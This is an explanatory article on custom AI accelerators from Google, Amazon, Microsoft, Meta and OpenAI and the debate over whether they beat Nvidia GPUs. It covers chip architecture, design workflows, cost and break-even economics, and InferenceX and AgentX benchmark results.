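# Custom AI chips built by cloud companies, and the debate over whether they beat GPUs

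## What custom AI chips are and who makes them

A custom AI chip is a processor that a large company designs, alone or with a specialist chip firm, for its own AI work. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta all have such chips in service, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, unveiled its first in June 2026. Most AI still runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), which are programmable parallel chips first made for drawing images. The data-centre versions come mainly from Nvidia. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) put Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at about 70%, and the companies that design their own chips still buy GPUs in large numbers. They hope custom chips will make computing cheaper and reduce their dependence on one supplier. Engineers, investors and the companies themselves disagree about whether the chips beat GPUs, and on which kinds of work.

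GPUs and custom AI chips are both accelerators, chips that do the arithmetic of AI models much faster than an ordinary processor. People in the industry often call a custom chip an ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit). Hyperscalers are the companies that run data centres on the largest scale.

### What an accelerator does

A language model splits text into tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one, and turns each token into a list of several thousand numbers. It passes the list through dozens of layers, each of which multiplies it by large tables of stored numbers, the model's parameters. This operation, called matrix multiplication, makes up nearly all the work. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) attributes about two-thirds of a typical model's parameters and arithmetic to one kind of block, the feed-forward network, which consists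 almost entirely of matrix multiplication. Most of the rest is in attention, which compares each token with those before it and also consists largely of matrix multiplication.

Each entry in the result is a sum of products, and no entry depends on another, so a chip can compute thousands of them at once. An ordinary processor has perhaps a few dozen cores, built for varied step-by-step programs. An accelerator uses much of its area for multiply-and-add units. Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) arranges them in a square grid called a systolic array, 256 units on a side in recent versions. The parameters stay in place while the inputs flow through, and each unit multiplies, adds, and passes its running sum to a neighbour, so one trip to memory supplies data for many multiplications. This saves energy, because fetching 64 bits from a separate memory chip takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules by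 Patel and Singh's figures, while an arithmetic operation on the chip takes only a few.

Training and inference place different demands on chips. In training, the model predicts the next token of a text, then the training software measures the error and adjusts every parameter slightly. This repeats over trillions of tokens. Training is commonly estimated to take six operations per parameter per token, or 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations for Meta's Llama 3 70B, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. A single chip performing ten quadrillion operations a second would need about 20 years. Developers therefore train on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so each chip needs fast arithmetic and fast links to its neighbours.

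Inference runs the trained model to produce answers, in two phases. During prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once, and its arithmetic speed is the main limit. During decode, it produces the reply one token at a time and has to read the parameters from memory again for every token. Microsoft's Maia 200, for example, can read 7 terabytes a second and do 5 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second, according to published figures. At those speeds, reading the 70 gigabytes of parameters in Llama 3 70B, stored at one byte each, would take 10 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token, about 140 billion operations, would take less than a thirtieth of a millisecond. With a single user, the chip's multipliers would therefore be idle more than 99% of the time during decode.

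Serving several hundred users together helps because the chip can read the parameters once for all of them. But each conversation also has its own key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for every earlier token, and the chip must read that too. Patel and Singh calculate that, with the same Llama model, the cache for one conversation of 128,000 tokens takes up 42.9 gigabytes. They state the general rule with the roofline model, in which a chip's attainable speed is the smaller of P and B × I, where P is its peak arithmetic rate, B is its memory bandwidth, and I is the number of operations the program does per byte it reads. I is small during decode, so memory bandwidth limits the speed. This is why accelerators carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted right beside the processor, and why designers of inference chips talk about memory at least as much as about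 arithmetic.

### What separates a custom chip from a GPU

Nvidia's data-centre GPUs also contain matrix units, but they are merchant chips, sold to any buyer. They have to support scientific simulation as well as AI, both training and inference, and the many existing programs written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. A company that orders a chip for its own data centres knows roughly which models will run on it, so it can leave out features those models don't use. All About Circuits argues that this saves chip area and power, which may make the chip cheaper to run. The company can also size the remaining parts to suit its models. In *Our eighth generation TPUs*, Google's announcement of its newest chips, Vahdat explains that Google sized the on-chip memory of its inference chip for the key-value caches of reasoning models in production.

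The word "custom" refers more to who ordered a chip than to how narrow its uses are. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes a visit to the laboratory where OpenAI tests its first chip, Jalapeño. The analysts watched it run open models from two Chinese developers, as well as the 1993 video game Doom. They reject the common description of the chip as specialised for OpenAI's own models and call it a general inference chip. Google, meanwhile, now sells its TPUs to outside companies.

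### From design to data centre

Jalapeño is also a useful example of how companies divide the work of making a chip, because those involved have said more than most about who did what. OpenAI (2026) says it designed the chip itself. It credits Broadcom, an American chip firm, with implementing the design in silicon and with the networking, and Celestica, an electronics manufacturer, with the boards and racks. Broadcom is the design partner, a firm that helps turn a customer's design into one that a factory can make.

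The customer first decides the architecture, which covers what the chip is for, how many arithmetic units and how much memory it has, and how data moves between them. OpenAI designed its chip only for inference. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes how OpenAI divided the chip into 64 slices, each with its own portion of the memory nearby, so that most data travels a short, predictable distance. OpenAI also decided against separate pools of chips for prefill and decode, because the balance between the two phases shifts through the day and a fixed split would leave one pool idle while requests queued at the other. Broadcom seems to have had the smaller part at this stage. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) reports that OpenAI did the core design and Broadcom contributed specific knowledge.

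Detailed circuit design comes next. Engineers describe every adder, register and link in code, and test that description in simulation long before the chip is made. The customer and its partner share this work. OpenAI used its own AI models to improve the arithmetic circuits, and told Shan and colleagues that this cut the area of the matrix engine by 10% and that of the vector units by 8%. Broadcom reuses blocks of logic across its customers' chips, which Tom's Hardware gives as one reason the company works quickly.

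Physical layout comes next and is the partner's main specialty. Engineers use software to place billions of transistors and the wires between them, then check that signals arrive on time and that no region draws too much power. When the layout passes, they send the final files to the factory, a step called tape-out. Any later change to the circuits requires new manufacturing masks and delays the chip by months.

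OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip took nine months from initial design to tape-out, which it believes is the fastest development of any advanced high-performance custom chip. Shan and colleagues give a longer timeline of about 16 months, with design work and the first hiring starting in mid-2024 and tape-out in November 2025. Tom's Hardware says a design from scratch usually takes 18 months to two years, so by the 16-month count Jalapeño was faster than usual, but not exceptionally so.

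TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes Jalapeño. It produces the main die on N3P, a process in its 3-nanometre family, and a smaller input/output die on a sister process. By August 2026 OpenAI had spent three months testing physical chips, which implies that about six months passed between tape-out and first samples. First samples are rarely final, and a revised version with roughly 25% better performance per watt was already in the factory that month.

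A bare die holds very little memory, so the next step is packaging. The main die and the stacks of HBM are mounted side by side on a common base using TSMC's CoWoS method. Jalapeño gets 216 gigabytes of HBM4, the newest generation, probably from Samsung. Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* lists advanced packaging among Broadcom's contributions, alongside the layout and the network. Celestica then builds the servers. Each tray holds eight chips, and each rack holds 16 trays. Broadcom's switches link all 128 chips in a rack, and up to 16 racks can form one system of 2,048 chips. A rack and the companion rack that holds its ordinary processors together draw about 160 kilowatts.

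The design partner does not provide the software, so the customer has to develop it. This includes a compiler, which translates models written in a general framework such as PyTorch into instructions for the chip. Google has a mature compiler, XLA. Gupta and Mugazambi (2026) promise in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* that code for the previous TPU will run unchanged on the new ones, with XLA handling even a new network layout. OpenAI's approach is more laborious. Its engineers, and increasingly its coding system Codex, tune the innermost routines, or kernels, almost instruction by instruction, and some run to 3,000 lines. OpenAI acknowledges in *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) that every new model family still needs new kernels. With Codex, though, it brought three open-weight models that were not in its original production plan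 to high performance within two months. GPU buyers get much of this software ready-made with CUDA.

OpenAI planned to deploy the first Jalapeño systems by the end of 2026. Shan and colleagues expect production to increase gradually through 2027, with most of the output late in the year.

### The programmes

Broadcom and Marvell together hold roughly 95% of the market for co-designing custom AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware. Broadcom has confirmed that Google, Meta and OpenAI are customers. Amazon's and Microsoft's design partners are less certain. Tom's Hardware lists Marvell as a partner of both, and according to trade reports, Amazon also works with Alchip and Microsoft with GUC, both Taiwanese design houses.

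**Google** has the oldest programme. It has developed TPUs with Broadcom since 2014, at first only for inference, and says the first version able to train models came in 2017. The seventh generation, Ironwood, reached customers in late 2025. In April 2026 Google announced the eighth, the first with separate chips for training (TPU 8t) and inference (TPU 8i). Vahdat says that hardware takes years to develop, and that Google had foreseen several years earlier how much inference demand would grow. Besides memory, the two chips differ in how they are connected. Google connects TPU 8t chips in a three-dimensional grid whose edges wrap around. In a block of 1,024 chips, arranged 8 by 8 by 16, a message to the farthest chip takes 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops. This suits training, where chips exchange data mostly with their neighbours. But many current models send each token to a few specialised sub-networks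 that may be on any chip, and for these the TPU 8i uses a different network that needs at most seven hops.

In its announcement of the TPU 8t and TPU 8i, Google says that its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, helped design the chips, but doesn't mention Broadcom or MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip firm. heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* reports that Broadcom co-designed the TPU 8t and that MediaTek has the lead on the TPU 8i. Google promised to make both generally available before the end of 2026. Google runs its Gemini models on TPUs and rents the chips through its cloud to outside customers, including Anthropic.

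**Amazon** acquired its design team in 2015 by buying Annapurna Labs, an Israeli firm. Annapurna develops both Inferentia, an earlier line for inference, and Trainium, which despite its name now handles both training and inference. The current Trainium3 became generally available in December 2025. The best-known installation uses the previous generation, with about 500,000 Trainium2 chips running for Anthropic in Indiana by October 2025. On 1 December 2026 Amazon added Trainium3SR, which takes the opposite approach to OpenAI's: Trainium3 handles prefill, and a second chip handles decode, keeping its data in SRAM, a fast on-chip memory. According to Dotson (2026), in *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference*, Amazon reports peaks of 2,200 tokens a second for the pair running its own Ergo model, against 400 for Trainium3 alone. The system is in limited preview. Trainium4 will follow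 in the second half of 2027, and Haranas (2026), in *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*, quotes Amazon's promise of ten times the 4-bit arithmetic of Trainium3 and five times the memory bandwidth.

**Microsoft** started later, presenting Maia 100, previously called Athena, in November 2023. According to Tom's Hardware, that chip never ran production AI services at scale. Maia 200 arrived in January 2026. *Deep dive into the Maia 200 architecture*, written by the chip's designers, Dighe and Levin (2026), calls it the company's first silicon and system optimised specifically for inference. In data centres in the United States, Europe and Australia, it runs OpenAI's models, Microsoft's own models and, according to *Microsoft's Maia 300 AI Chip Aims To Make AI Cheaper And Faster* (Chiappetta, 2026), limited workloads of the Copilot assistant.

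Its successor, Maia 300, was announced on 12 October 2026 and is not yet deployed. Deutscher (2026), in *Microsoft debuts multichiplet Maia 300 inference accelerator*, describes four computing dies made on TSMC's 2-nanometre process and eight stacks of HBM4 memory. The HBM4 gives it as much memory as Rubin, Nvidia's newest GPU, but about 20% less bandwidth. Schilling (2026), in *Microsoft Maia 300*, gives its power as 1 kilowatt. Microsoft intends to install more than a million of the chips and, over time, to make Maia its main source of inference capacity. Kitson (2026), in *Microsoft Maia 300 chip to reduce dependence on Nvidia*, reports that the million are planned by next year. But Microsoft has not said what share of its AI work Maia will carry, and deployment begins only in 2027, as Peddie (2026) points out in *Microsoft builds Maia 300 for inference*.

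**Meta** sells almost no cloud computing, and designed its chips first for the systems that rank posts and advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. It has installed hundreds of thousands of these chips, called MTIA (Meta Training and Inference Accelerator). In March 2026 it announced four more, spaced about six months apart. According to IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*, MTIA 300, in production since the middle of 2026, trains ranking and recommendation models; MTIA 400 adds generative AI; and MTIA 450 and 500 concentrate on decode, with mass deployment of the 500 due in late 2027. Broadcom is co-developing the chips under an agreement that runs to 2029. Meta says MTIA does not replace Nvidia's GPUs, which it uses to train its largest models.

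OpenAI is not a cloud company, but it also has its own custom chip, Jalapeño. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) notes that the chip is not for training, so OpenAI too will need Nvidia and others for that. A second generation is well into development. Anthropic confirmed in August 2026 that it is also looking to build a chip.

The table gives the main published figures, with Rubin for comparison. FP8 and FP4 are 8-bit and 4-bit number formats. Using fewer bits makes arithmetic faster and cheaper to run but can make a model less accurate. Tom's Hardware lists the MTIA bandwidths in terabits, which is almost certainly a mistake for terabytes.

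| Chip | Main use | Peak compute (quadrillion operations/s) | Memory | Bandwidth | Power | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Ironwood | both | 4.6 FP8 | 192 GB | 7.4 TB/s | – | Tom's Hardware |
| Google TPU 8t | training | 12.6 FP4 | 216 GB | 6.5 TB/s | – | Gupta and Mugazambi |
| Google TPU 8i | inference | 10.1 FP4 | 288 GB | 8.6 TB/s | – | Gupta and Mugazambi |
| Amazon Trainium3 | both | 2.5 FP8 | 144 GB | 4.9 TB/s | – | Tom's Hardware |
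| Microsoft Maia 200 | inference | 5 FP8, 10 FP4 | 216 GB | 7 TB/s | 750 W | Tom's Hardware |
| Microsoft Maia 300 (2027) | inference | up to 36% above Maia 200 | 288 GB | 18 TB/s | 1 kW | Peddie; Schilling |
| Meta MTIA 400 | both | 6 FP8, 18 FP4 | 288 GB | 9.2 TB/s | 1.2 kW | Tom's Hardware |
| Meta MTIA 500 (2027) | inference | 10 FP8, 30 FP4 | up to 512 GB | 27.6 TB/s | 1.7 kW | Tom's Hardware |
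| OpenAI Jalapeño | inference | 3.4 FP8, 13.4 FP4 | 216 GB | 15.4 TB/s | 700 W | Tom's Hardware |
| Nvidia Rubin (GPU) | both | 35 FP4 | 288 GB | about 22 TB/s | 1.8–2.3 kW | Shan and colleagues; Deutscher |

These are peak rates, which no chip sustains, and Rubin has two large computing dies where Jalapeño has one. The ratio of compute to memory bandwidth is more useful for comparison than either number alone. At 4-bit precision, the TPU 8t can do about 1,900 operations for every byte it reads from memory, which suits training. The ratio is about 1,200 for the TPU 8i and under 900 for Jalapeño, both closer to what decode needs. For Rubin, which Nvidia sells for both training and inference, it is about 1,600.

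## The case for custom chips and the case for GPUs

Designers of custom chips base their case on how predictable a language model's arithmetic is. Most of the operations are known before the program starts, so a chip built for those operations can leave out circuits that a GPU needs for less predictable programs. The companies that pay for the chips talk more about price, and those that also train models want to design the chip and the model to suit each other.

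### The argument from architecture

For example, a systolic array of four units might hold the parameters 1 and 2 in its top row and 3 and 4 in its bottom row. Given the input (5, 6), it should produce 5 × 1 + 6 × 3 = 23 and 5 × 2 + 6 × 4 = 34. Given (7, 8), it should produce 31 and 46. The first number of each input enters the top row from the left, and the second enters the bottom row one step later. At every step, each unit multiplies its latest input by its parameter, adds any sum arriving from above, and passes the new sum down and the input to the right.

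| Step | Top left (holds 1) | Top right (holds 2) | Bottom left (holds 3) | Bottom right (holds 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 1 = 5 | – | – | – |
| 2 | 7 × 1 = 7 | 5 × 2 = 10 | 5 + 6 × 3 = **23** | – |
| 3 | – | 7 × 2 = 14 | 7 + 8 × 3 = **31** | 10 + 6 × 4 = **34** |
| 4 | – | – | – | 14 + 8 × 4 = **46** |

The results, in bold, come out of the bottom row. The array read each input number from memory once and used it twice. A TPU's much larger grid uses each number it reads in 256 multiplications, and no unit has to fetch an instruction for each multiplication.

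The drawback is that units sit idle for part of the time, and in the example they work in only half of the 16 available slots. A grid n units wide needs m + 2n − 2 steps to process m inputs, and each unit works in m of them. The units of a 256-wide grid are busy 89% of the time with 4,096 inputs, but only 11% with 64, unless the next multiplication starts before the current one finishes. Units also sit idle when the table of parameters is smaller than the grid, and a 128-by-128 table fills only a quarter of it.

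A GPU divides its work among thousands of threads, which are short sequences of instructions, and runs them in groups called warps. When one warp is waiting for memory, a hardware scheduler switches to another. This helps with programs that branch often or read memory irregularly. In *Jensen Huang*, an April 2026 interview with Nvidia's then chief executive, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel relayed AI researchers' view that a TPU doesn't have to use chip area for such schedulers.

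Chen, Shan and Gao (2026) make a similar case for Amazon's Trainium in *AWS Challenger*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis. They say Trainium was built from the start around tiles, the blocks into which programmers cut large matrices, whereas Nvidia has added AI hardware to a graphics design piece by piece. Nvidia added matrix units in its Volta generation in 2017, then a unit for moving tiles in Hopper and a special memory for running sums in Blackwell. In their tests, which Amazon's chip team helped check, Trainium3 could use its full memory bandwidth even for small transfers, which they say Nvidia's GPUs cannot do. Nvidia's history also suggests that the gap is narrowing, because each addition copies something that a purpose-built chip does.

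Designers also save space and energy in the chip's own fast memory. In an ordinary processor, much of this memory is a cache, where the hardware controls what to keep. Trainium and Maia 200 instead use scratchpads, where software controls what to load, where to put it and when to overwrite it. A cache needs extra circuits to track and look up its contents. In *Maia 200*, Microsoft's technical paper on the chip, Xu, Heddes and colleagues (2026) say these circuits add 30–35% to the memory's area and energy use and slow access by 10–15%. But memory takes up less than 20% of Maia 200, so by these figures cache circuits would have added at most about 7% to the chip's area. The energy saving and closer control over data movement probably matter more than the space saved.

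Scratchpads suit AI because a compiler can plan most of a model's memory accesses in advance. Mixture-of-experts models are one exception, because they choose at run time which sub-networks, or experts, will handle each token. Maia 200 deals with this by placing small control processors beside the arithmetic units. Xu and colleagues concede that caches are easier to program and let programmers get a working program sooner. GPUs also have scratchpads, which expert programmers use, but the hardware schedules the warps and programmers cannot control that scheduling.

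Microsoft's engineers tested Maia 200 on 6,143 matrix multiplications. The largest ran at up to 99.7% of the chip's peak 16-bit speed and 96% of its peak 8-bit speed. But when memory was the limit, the chip used at most 51% of its bandwidth in 16-bit and 56% in 8-bit. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the small size of those matrices. The low bandwidth use is less encouraging for decode, where memory is usually the bottleneck. The engineers also cite internal data showing that Maia 200 costs 30% less over its life than any other accelerator Microsoft runs, but they publish neither the data nor a direct comparison with a GPU.

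### What the buyer saves

Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. At a margin of 75%, a chip sells for four times what it costs to make, so a company that could have an equivalent chip made at cost would save three-quarters of the price.

A company that pays a design partner doesn't get its chips at cost, a point Huang stressed in the interview. He put Nvidia's margin at 70%, "let's say", and the margin on custom chips at 65%, and asked what the customer was saving. If both chips cost c to make, his figures give a price of 3.33c for the GPU and 2.86c for the custom chip, a saving of 14%. But if Nvidia's margin is 75%, close to what it reports, the saving doubles to 29%. Huang gave no source for the 65%.

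*Huang Isn't Planning to Wake Up a Loser*, a response to the interview from the investment newsletter MBI Deep Dives, points out a larger problem with the comparison. Nvidia earns its margin on the whole chip, while a partner such as Broadcom earns its margin only on its own contribution. The newsletter says cloud companies buy wafers directly from TSMC and memory directly from its makers. In its example, Nvidia sells a chip with $6,000 of components for $30,000. A cloud company that buys the components itself and pays Broadcom $8,000 gets it for $14,000, a saving of 53%.

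The example somewhat favors custom chips. A price of $30,000 implies a margin of 80%, in line with the research group Epoch AI's estimate for Nvidia's Blackwell chips alone. But Nvidia mostly sells whole servers and racks, which may have lower margins. At Nvidia's company-wide margin, the same chip would cost about $23,800 and the saving would be 41%. If the partner buys the wafers and memory and resells them at a markup, the saving falls closer to Huang's figure.

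A custom chip can therefore be slower than a GPU and still be worth having. Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Huang that it only has to be no more than 70% worse. In general, its performance as a fraction of the GPU's must exceed its cost as a fraction of the GPU's. If Nvidia earns a 70% margin and the custom chip partner earns none, that threshold is 30%. It is 86% if the partner's margin is Huang's figure of 65%, and 47% in the newsletter's example. Adding equal power, building and networking costs to both chips raises the threshold in every case.

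Development costs come on top. Let F be the cost of developing the chip, G the lifetime cost of one GPU and K that of one custom chip. N custom chips do the work of rN GPUs, so they save r × N × G and cost F + N × K. The programme breaks even when

N = F / (r × G − K).

The table uses invented figures, purely to illustrate the formula, with F = $600 million and K = $28,000.

| Case | r | G | Saving per chip | Chips needed to break even |
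|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly fast chip | 0.8 | $50,000 | $12,000 | 50,000 |
| Slower chip | 0.6 | $50,000 | $2,000 | 300,000 |
| At the threshold | 0.56 | $50,000 | $0 | never |
| Fairly fast chip, cheaper GPU | 0.8 | $40,000 | $4,000 | 150,000 |

From the first row to the second, performance falls by a quarter and the number of chips needed rises sixfold. If performance is below 0.56, every chip adds to the loss. The last row shows what would happen if Nvidia responded by cutting its price, which its margin gives it plenty of room to do.

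Custom chips make more financial sense for companies that need enormous numbers of them. MBI Deep Dives adds that F should include the engineers who maintain the software, and what they might have earned the company on other work. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told shareholders in April 2026 that at scale Trainium would save tens of billions of dollars a year in capital spending. He also put Trainium2's price-performance about 30% above that of comparable GPUs, and Trainium3's another 30–40% above Trainium2's. These figures come from the chips' seller, and the savings are a forecast. Huang scorned such claims and challenged Amazon and Google to prove them on public benchmarks, which the two companies had avoided. Chips from both have since appeared on one, SemiAnalysis' InferenceX.

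Outside sales would spread the development cost over more chips. Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026), in *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon*, report that Amazon will start selling Trainium3 to other companies in 2027. They think Amazon has a good chance of succeeding because existing chip sellers charge large markups.

### Fitting the chip to the model

Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, argues in a Sequoia podcast interview, *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, that the largest gains come from designing the model, software and chip together. He says that improving each one twofold separately would give an eightfold gain, while designing them together can give a hundredfold gain, though the hundredfold figure is only illustrative. For example, he says Google shaped one recent Gemini model for the sixth generation of its TPU and the next for the seventh, and that a model built for the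 newer chip runs noticeably worse on the older one.

Some of this depends on matrix shapes, as with the 128 by 128 table on a 256-wide grid, and some depends on how the chips are networked. Nvidia's NVLink connects 72 GPUs through switches, so any GPU can reach any other directly. Google can link about 8,000 TPUs at very high bandwidth, but without switches, so messages have to pass through other chips. Dylan Patel says OpenAI's models are sparser than Anthropic's, meaning they use a smaller share of their parameters for each token. He thinks TPUs could be a terrible choice for OpenAI, and GPUs could be an equally bad choice for training Google's and Anthropic's models.

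This argument is strong for Google, which designs both the chips and the models, and for OpenAI now that it does the same. It is weaker for a cloud company whose customers bring models designed elsewhere. The argument also applies to GPUs. The Chinese developer DeepSeek shaped the experts in its V3 model for Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, and those in V4 for Blackwell and a Huawei chip. Google's TPUs run DeepSeek's models badly, although they run Google's own models very well.

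Fitting a model to one chip also makes it harder to move to another. The investor Gavin Baker, quoted by MBI Deep Dives, expects this to help Nvidia because most very large mixture-of-experts models run best on its switched network. He thinks only Google's teams, and increasingly Anthropic's, can work across models, chips and networks, and that other developers cannot copy them.

### Huang's case for GPUs

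Huang mainly argued in the Patel interview that new algorithms have sped up AI far more than new circuits have, and that programmable chips make those algorithms easier to invent. By his account, transistors improved by about 75% in the three years between Hopper and Blackwell, while energy efficiency improved 50 times, which leaves a factor of about 29 for everything else. Huang credited much of that to mixture-of-experts models and new ways of spreading them over many chips, and said Nvidia could not have done that work without CUDA. He added that matrix multiplication is only part of AI. Researchers may next want a new attention mechanism, or a model that combines the word-by-word method of today's chatbots with diffusion, the method behind many image generators.

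Much of that factor of 29 has little to do with programmability. Huang mentioned packaging, number formats and system design elsewhere in the interview, and the designers of custom chips can improve all of these too. Their chips are also more programmable than his argument implies. Maia 200's vector units run programs in C++, and OpenAI's Jalapeño can run Doom. An algorithm that used little matrix multiplication would still be a serious problem for a chip made mostly of multipliers, but model designs have not yet changed that much. Amazon's new Ergo model, as Xie and colleagues describe it, contains no architectural innovation from after January 2025. Ergo is a deliberately conservative design, though, and one model is weak evidence about what researchers will want in 2029, when chips now being designed will be in use.

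CUDA also attracts developers because so many machines run it. Huang said several hundred million Nvidia GPUs are in use, in every major cloud and in companies' own buildings, so a developer who writes for CUDA can run the program almost anywhere. The software is also well tested. When something fails, he said, the fault is more likely to be in the developer's code than in the large body of code underneath it.

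Dwarkesh Patel replied that the buyers who matter most don't need this. About 60% of Nvidia's revenue comes from five hyperscalers, which can afford to write their own kernels, and OpenAI developed a language, Triton, partly for writing them. AI models may soon do much of this work, since a computer can easily check whether a kernel is correct and how fast it runs. Huang answered that Nvidia's engineers know the chips better than anyone and often make a lab's software two or three times faster. He added that most of the GPUs hyperscalers buy are for their cloud customers, who include tens of thousands of AI companies without engineers who can write kernels.

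His second answer is more convincing. Haranas reports that Amazon is enthusiastic about Trainium but still plans to install 2 million more Nvidia GPUs over the next two years, citing demand from almost every group of customers. In the Sequoia interview, Dylan Patel agrees that the largest laboratories need CUDA less and less. He argues that what people call the CUDA advantage increasingly comes from open models that Chinese developers have designed for GPUs. A small company that wants to run one of these models will choose Nvidia even if it writes no CUDA code itself. Google could respond by releasing strong open models designed for TPUs.

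Huang also pointed to the range of Nvidia's buyers. Its chips do fluid dynamics, particle physics and drug discovery, so their owner can always find another use for them or another customer to rent them. As Dwarkesh Patel objected, Nvidia doesn't earn its tens of billions a quarter from drug companies. But that flexibility is valuable to a cloud company even if it goes unused, because a custom chip that loses its main customer may have no other. Google faces the least risk of this, since MBI Deep Dives notes that Search, YouTube, advertising and Gemini would keep its TPUs busy even with no outside demand.

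Huang thought few outside customers wanted custom chips. He attributed all the growth of TPUs and Trainium to Anthropic, which he said had chosen them because Google and Amazon invested billions in the company early on in return for its use of their chips. He said Nvidia was not in a position to make such investments then, and that it was his mistake not to have seen that AI laboratories needed that much money from their suppliers.

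Finally, Huang argued that Nvidia can deliver. It had made purchase commitments of almost $100 billion for chips, memory and packaging, and he said suppliers expand for Nvidia because they know it can sell what they make. It also promises a new generation of chips every year, with Rubin Ultra due in 2027 and Feynman in 2028. But Huang also said that no component shortage lasts more than two or three years. If so, Nvidia's head start in buying components shouldn't last much longer. Shortages can also help custom chips. MBI Deep Dives observes that when computing power is scarce, customers sign with whoever has some, which makes it hard to tell whether they prefer one chip to another.

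### Cancelled and late chips

When an interviewer asked Huang about rival chips, he told them to look at how many had been cancelled. The best-known case is Tesla's Dojo, a supercomputer for training the company's driving software on chips of its own design. Tesla disbanded the Dojo team in August 2025, and Elon Musk called the planned second version an "evolutionary dead end". In January 2026 Musk announced that work on a third version would resume.

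Microsoft's Maia 100 never saw large-scale production use, and its successor, Maia 200, came late. The Information reported in June 2025 that Microsoft had delayed mass production of the newer chip by at least six months, into 2026, after design changes and the loss of staff. Microsoft now uses Maia 200 in production, so a chip programme can survive one disappointing generation.

A delay does harm beyond the lost time, because the chip then has to compete with a newer GPU. In the illustrative figures above, a custom chip with 80% of a GPU's performance pays for itself after 50,000 units. If it slips by a year and the next GPU does 50% more work for the same lifetime cost, the chip's relative performance falls to 53%. This is below the 56% threshold, so the chip would not pay for itself at any volume.

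Amazon's own dates for Trainium4 have held, though it sometimes looks like another late chip. When Amazon previewed it in December 2025, Semafor's *Amazon’s AI chip upgrades fuel broader fears about depreciation* (2025) supposed that it would come in 2026, but that was the reporter's guess. Amazon said in February 2026 that deliveries would start in 2027. In April, Jassy said broad availability was about 18 months away, or roughly October 2027, which fits the current target of the second half of that year. Amazon has meanwhile raised the promised gain in 4-bit arithmetic over Trainium3 from six times to ten. Even on schedule, Trainium4 will come some 19 to 24 months after Trainium3, while Nvidia aims for a new generation every 12 months.

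The largest companies can absorb the money lost on a failed design. The illustrative $600 million programme would equal 0.3% of the roughly $200 billion Amazon planned to invest in 2026. They lose more by having to buy GPUs at Nvidia's price for the work the chip was supposed to do.

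## What benchmarks and sales show

Google's Ironwood and Amazon's Trainium3 joined a public benchmark in autumn 2026, so outsiders can now check some of the claims about cost. There is less evidence on whether other companies can program the chips and how many want to buy them.

### How the tests work

SemiAnalysis runs InferenceX, a benchmark that serves open models on different accelerators and counts the tokens each chip handles. Its older tests send unrelated requests of a fixed length, such as 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out. Coding agents instead send dozens of requests in a row, each repeating the conversation so far, and run tools or start helper agents in between. In August 2026 SemiAnalysis added AgentX, a test that imitates this traffic. Its dataset cost more than $3 million to build, according to *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026).

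SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology* describes the procedure. Volunteers let the firm record their sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the published set contains 393 sessions. The recordings include the timing and length of each request but replace the text with a code for every block of 64 tokens. A repeated code marks a passage that an earlier request already contained. The test software fills the blocks with made-up tokens but preserves the repetition. The repetition matters because a server that still has a conversation's key-value cache doesn't need to process the same passage again. The median request has 142,016 tokens of input and 444 of output.

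Each simulated user starts partway through a session and, like a real agent, sends the next request only after the replies it depends on have arrived. After a warm-up, SemiAnalysis measures for an hour, then repeats the run with more users. With more users, a chip handles more tokens in total but replies to each user more slowly. The results therefore form a curve, and SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference* recommends comparing chips at the same speed per user. AgentX bases that speed on the slower gaps between tokens. If 90% of the gaps last 10 milliseconds or less, the speed is 100 tokens a second.

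SemiAnalysis calculates cost per token by dividing its estimate of a chip's hourly cost to its owner by the number of tokens the chip handles in an hour.

### Ironwood against Blackwell

In September, Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026) published the first outside results for Ironwood, also called TPUv7, in *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*. They compared Ironwood with the B200 and B300, two versions of Nvidia's Blackwell GPU. They ran Qwen 3.5, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, at 8-bit precision in the older fixed-length test. Their headline result was that Ironwood delivered up to 50% more performance per dollar.

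| | Ironwood | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated cost per chip-hour | about $1.21 | $1.73 | $2.26 |
| Tokens per second per chip, at 20 tokens/s per user | 9,364 | 8,903 | 8,925 |
| Cost per million tokens at that speed | $0.036 | $0.054 | $0.070 |
| Average wait for the first token at that speed | 5.41 s | 3.75 s | 2.40 s |
| Cost per million tokens at 100 tokens/s per user | $0.181 | $0.222 | $0.276 |

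The first and third rows follow partly from the other published figures. At 20 tokens a second, Ironwood handled 50% more tokens per dollar than the B200 and 96% more than the more expensive B300. It handled only 5% more tokens than either, so most of its lead came from its lower hourly cost. At 100 tokens a second, Ironwood's tokens were still 19% cheaper than the B200's, although the costs imply that it handled about 14% fewer. The B200's tokens were cheaper when the median response took around 30 seconds.

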